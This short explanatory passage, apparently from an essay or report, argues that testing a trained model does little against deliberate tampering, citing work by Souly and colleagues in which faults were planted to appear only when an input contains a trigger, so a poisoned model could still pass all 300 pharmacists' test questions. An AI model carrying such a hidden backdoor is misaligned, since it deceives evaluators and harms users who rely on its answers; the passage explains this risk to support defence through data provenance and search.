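A training test is least useful against deliberate tampering. Souly and colleagues planted faults that appeared only when the input contained a particular trigger. A model with such a fault could answer all 300 of the pharmacists' questions correctly, so the company would instead have to control where its data come from and search the full set.
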